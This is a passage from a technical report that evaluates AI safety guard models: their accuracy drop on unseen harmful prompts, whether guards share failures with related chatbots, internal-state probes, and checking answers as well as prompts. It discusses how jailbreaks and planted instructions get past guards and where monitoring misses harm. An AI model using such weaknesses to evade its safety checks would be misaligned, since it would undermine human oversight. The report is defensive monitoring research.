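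The study's main finding is a large drop in accuracy on the unseen prompts, 57 percentage points for Qwen3Guard-8B. Part of the published drop comes from the mix of prompts. The 1,300 known prompts include 500 harmless ones, which most guards pass correctly, while 135 of the 145 unseen prompts are harmful. A guard that rarely flags anything would therefore score much lower on the unseen set even if it caught the same share of harmful prompts in both. The last two columns of the table correct for this using Young's totals. They give ranges because the totals don't show how each guard did on the ten harmless unseen prompts.

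| Guard | Accuracy, known | Accuracy, unseen | Harmful known prompts caught | Harmful unseen prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–45% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 18–26% |
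| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The three best guards did worse on the unseen prompts than on the known ones. Llama Guard 3 8B did not, catching about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set. Young suspects that some makers trained their guards on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the data can't prove it. The new prompts may just be harder.

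Llama Guard 3 8B scored low on Young's known harmful prompts, although its F1 on HarmBench prompts was 99% in Qwen's tests. The low score may partly reflect what the guard is designed to detect. About 700 of Young's 800 known prompts were jailbreaks, and Qwen3Guard has a category for attempts to override a model's instructions, whatever they ask for, while Llama Guard's categories describe kinds of harm. Qwen found that its own guard's scores also depended on what counts as unsafe. That guard gives borderline cases a third label, "controversial". Counting those cases as unsafe raised the 8B guard's F1 from 76% to 91% on one test set and lowered it from 83% to 69% on another.

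Smaller guards beat larger ones in two families. Llama Guard 3 1B scored 59.9% against 48.4% for the 8B version, but it also got 36% of harmless prompts wrong, compared with 3%. Averaging each guard's accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts gives about 61% and 60%, so the 1B version's lead came mostly from flagging more prompts overall. ShieldGemma-2B scored 62.4% against 54.7% for the 9B version, and it still leads after the same averaging. However, its accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% depending on the instructions wrapped around the prompt, so the result could easily change in another set-up. In Qwen's tests the larger guards were slightly better, though the smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, came within two points of the 8B version on English prompts.

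Two guards, Nemotron Safety Guard and Granite Guardian 3.2, sometimes answered the prompt instead of labelling it, in 13.6% and 11.1% of cases. Young thinks this came from their earlier training as assistants. Users wouldn't see these answers, because a screen discards the guard's text, but the program reading the verdicts has to treat a missing verdict as a block. People can also word a message to mislead a guard. In OpenAI's chat tests, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard resisted instructions planted by a user 51% of the time, compared with 64% for its parent.

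### Does a guard miss more when it protects a relative?

Young tested the guards with no chatbot behind them, so the results provide evidence about *p*₁ but not *J*. OpenAI's comparison has the same gap. A team could fill it by pairing each of several guards with each of several chatbots and counting the joint failures.

Here are invented counts for 1,000 harmful prompts, using one guard and one chatbot from each of the Llama and Qwen families. The coincident-failure ratio is in brackets.

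| | Llama chatbot answers 300 | Qwen chatbot answers 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama guard misses 100 | 60 (2.0) | 30 (1.5) |
| Qwen guard misses 120 | 50 (1.4) | 50 (2.1) |

Looking only at the Llama chatbot, the Qwen guard lets through 50 harmful answers and the Llama guard 60. But this comparison mixes kinship with the general quality of the two guards. To isolate kinship, the team can multiply the ratios for the related pairs and divide by those for the unrelated pairs. The individual failure rates cancel, which leaves only the joint counts:

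(60 × 50) / (30 × 50) = 2

The square root, about 1.4, is the average effect per pair, so in this example using a guard to protect a related model raises joint failures by about 40%. A result near 1 would mean the team could ignore whether the two are related and choose the most accurate guard, as the evidence on factual errors suggests.

One thousand prompts are barely enough, because the 95% interval for that 1.4 would run from about 1.05 to 1.9 if the four counts were independent. A serious test needs several thousand. The team should also set each guard's cut-off so that they all flag the same share of harmless prompts.

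Existing guard models differ in training data as well as family, so a cleaner comparison would fine-tune a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same set of labels. This is practical, since the first Llama Guard took about 10,500 examples and one machine with eight processors. Adding NVIDIA's guard would help show whether a guard with Llama weights but another company's labels still shares Llama's failures.

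### Reading the model's internal state

A probe can replace the guard's written verdict. Zhao and colleagues built a probe called Latent Guard, which labels a prompt by checking whether the model's internal state is closer to its states for harmful prompts or for harmless ones. On Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly labeled 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B.

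Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, read every layer instead of one. Their method, HERALD, measures how strongly each layer's state points towards harm, summarises the resulting curve in seven numbers, and passes these to a classifier with fewer than 300 weights. HERALD needs 262 kilobytes of storage for an 8-billion-weight model, while a separate guard model with a similar number of weights needs about 14 gigabytes.

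The paper compares HERALD with four unnamed guards on eight sets of prompts. HERALD had an average F1 of 89.3% when reading OLMo2-7B, just above the best guard's 87.8%. It averaged 85% to 86% when reading Llama, Mistral or Qwen models, second to that guard. According to the text, HERALD beat every guard on jailbreaks whichever model it read, but the published scores support this only for OLMo2-7B. HERALD trailed the best guard by at least eight points on OpenAI's moderation set.

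The probe can read either the derivative or the unchanged parent. Reading the derivative, as HyperSafe does, adds almost no computation because the derivative processes the prompt anyway. This suits acquired failures, where the model still represents the prompt as harmful but no longer refuses it. However, the cut-off may need resetting after each fine-tune, and if the derivative represents a harmful prompt as harmless, both the model and the probe will miss the harm. Reading the parent avoids resetting the cut-off but requires a second pass through a full-sized model. That pass still takes less computation than a refusal check, because the parent doesn't have to write a reply.

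### Checking the answer

Some harm appears only in the model's response. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, so a parent screen would pass it, and so would a perfect prompt classifier.

Checking answers also helps when the derivative has knowledge that the guard lacks. A guard that misreads the request about "haircuts" is more likely to catch the harm in a reply that explains step by step how to mislead an auditor. Checking answers should also raise fewer false alarms, because an alarming question can go through if its answer is harmless. Qwen found that public test sets differ more in which prompts they label harmful than in which replies they label harmful.

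Evidence from a model's internal signals supports the same conclusion. In *HARC*, two of three jailbreaks produced strong harmfulness and refusal signals after the model began replying, too late to change what it was writing. A probe that monitored these signals during the reply could still stop the reply.

The main drawback is delay, because the system has to hold back each answer until the check is complete. Qwen's streaming guard instead labels each fragment as the chatbot produces it, but is somewhat less accurate. OpenAI uses small classifiers to find conversations on sensitive subjects and sends only those to its slower reasoning model. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computing in some of its recent launches.

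An answer check also makes a private copy of the parent less useful to an attacker. The check depends on the derivative's reply, which an attacker who has never used the chatbot can only estimate from the parent's reply. That estimate could be quite good if the fine-tuning was light.
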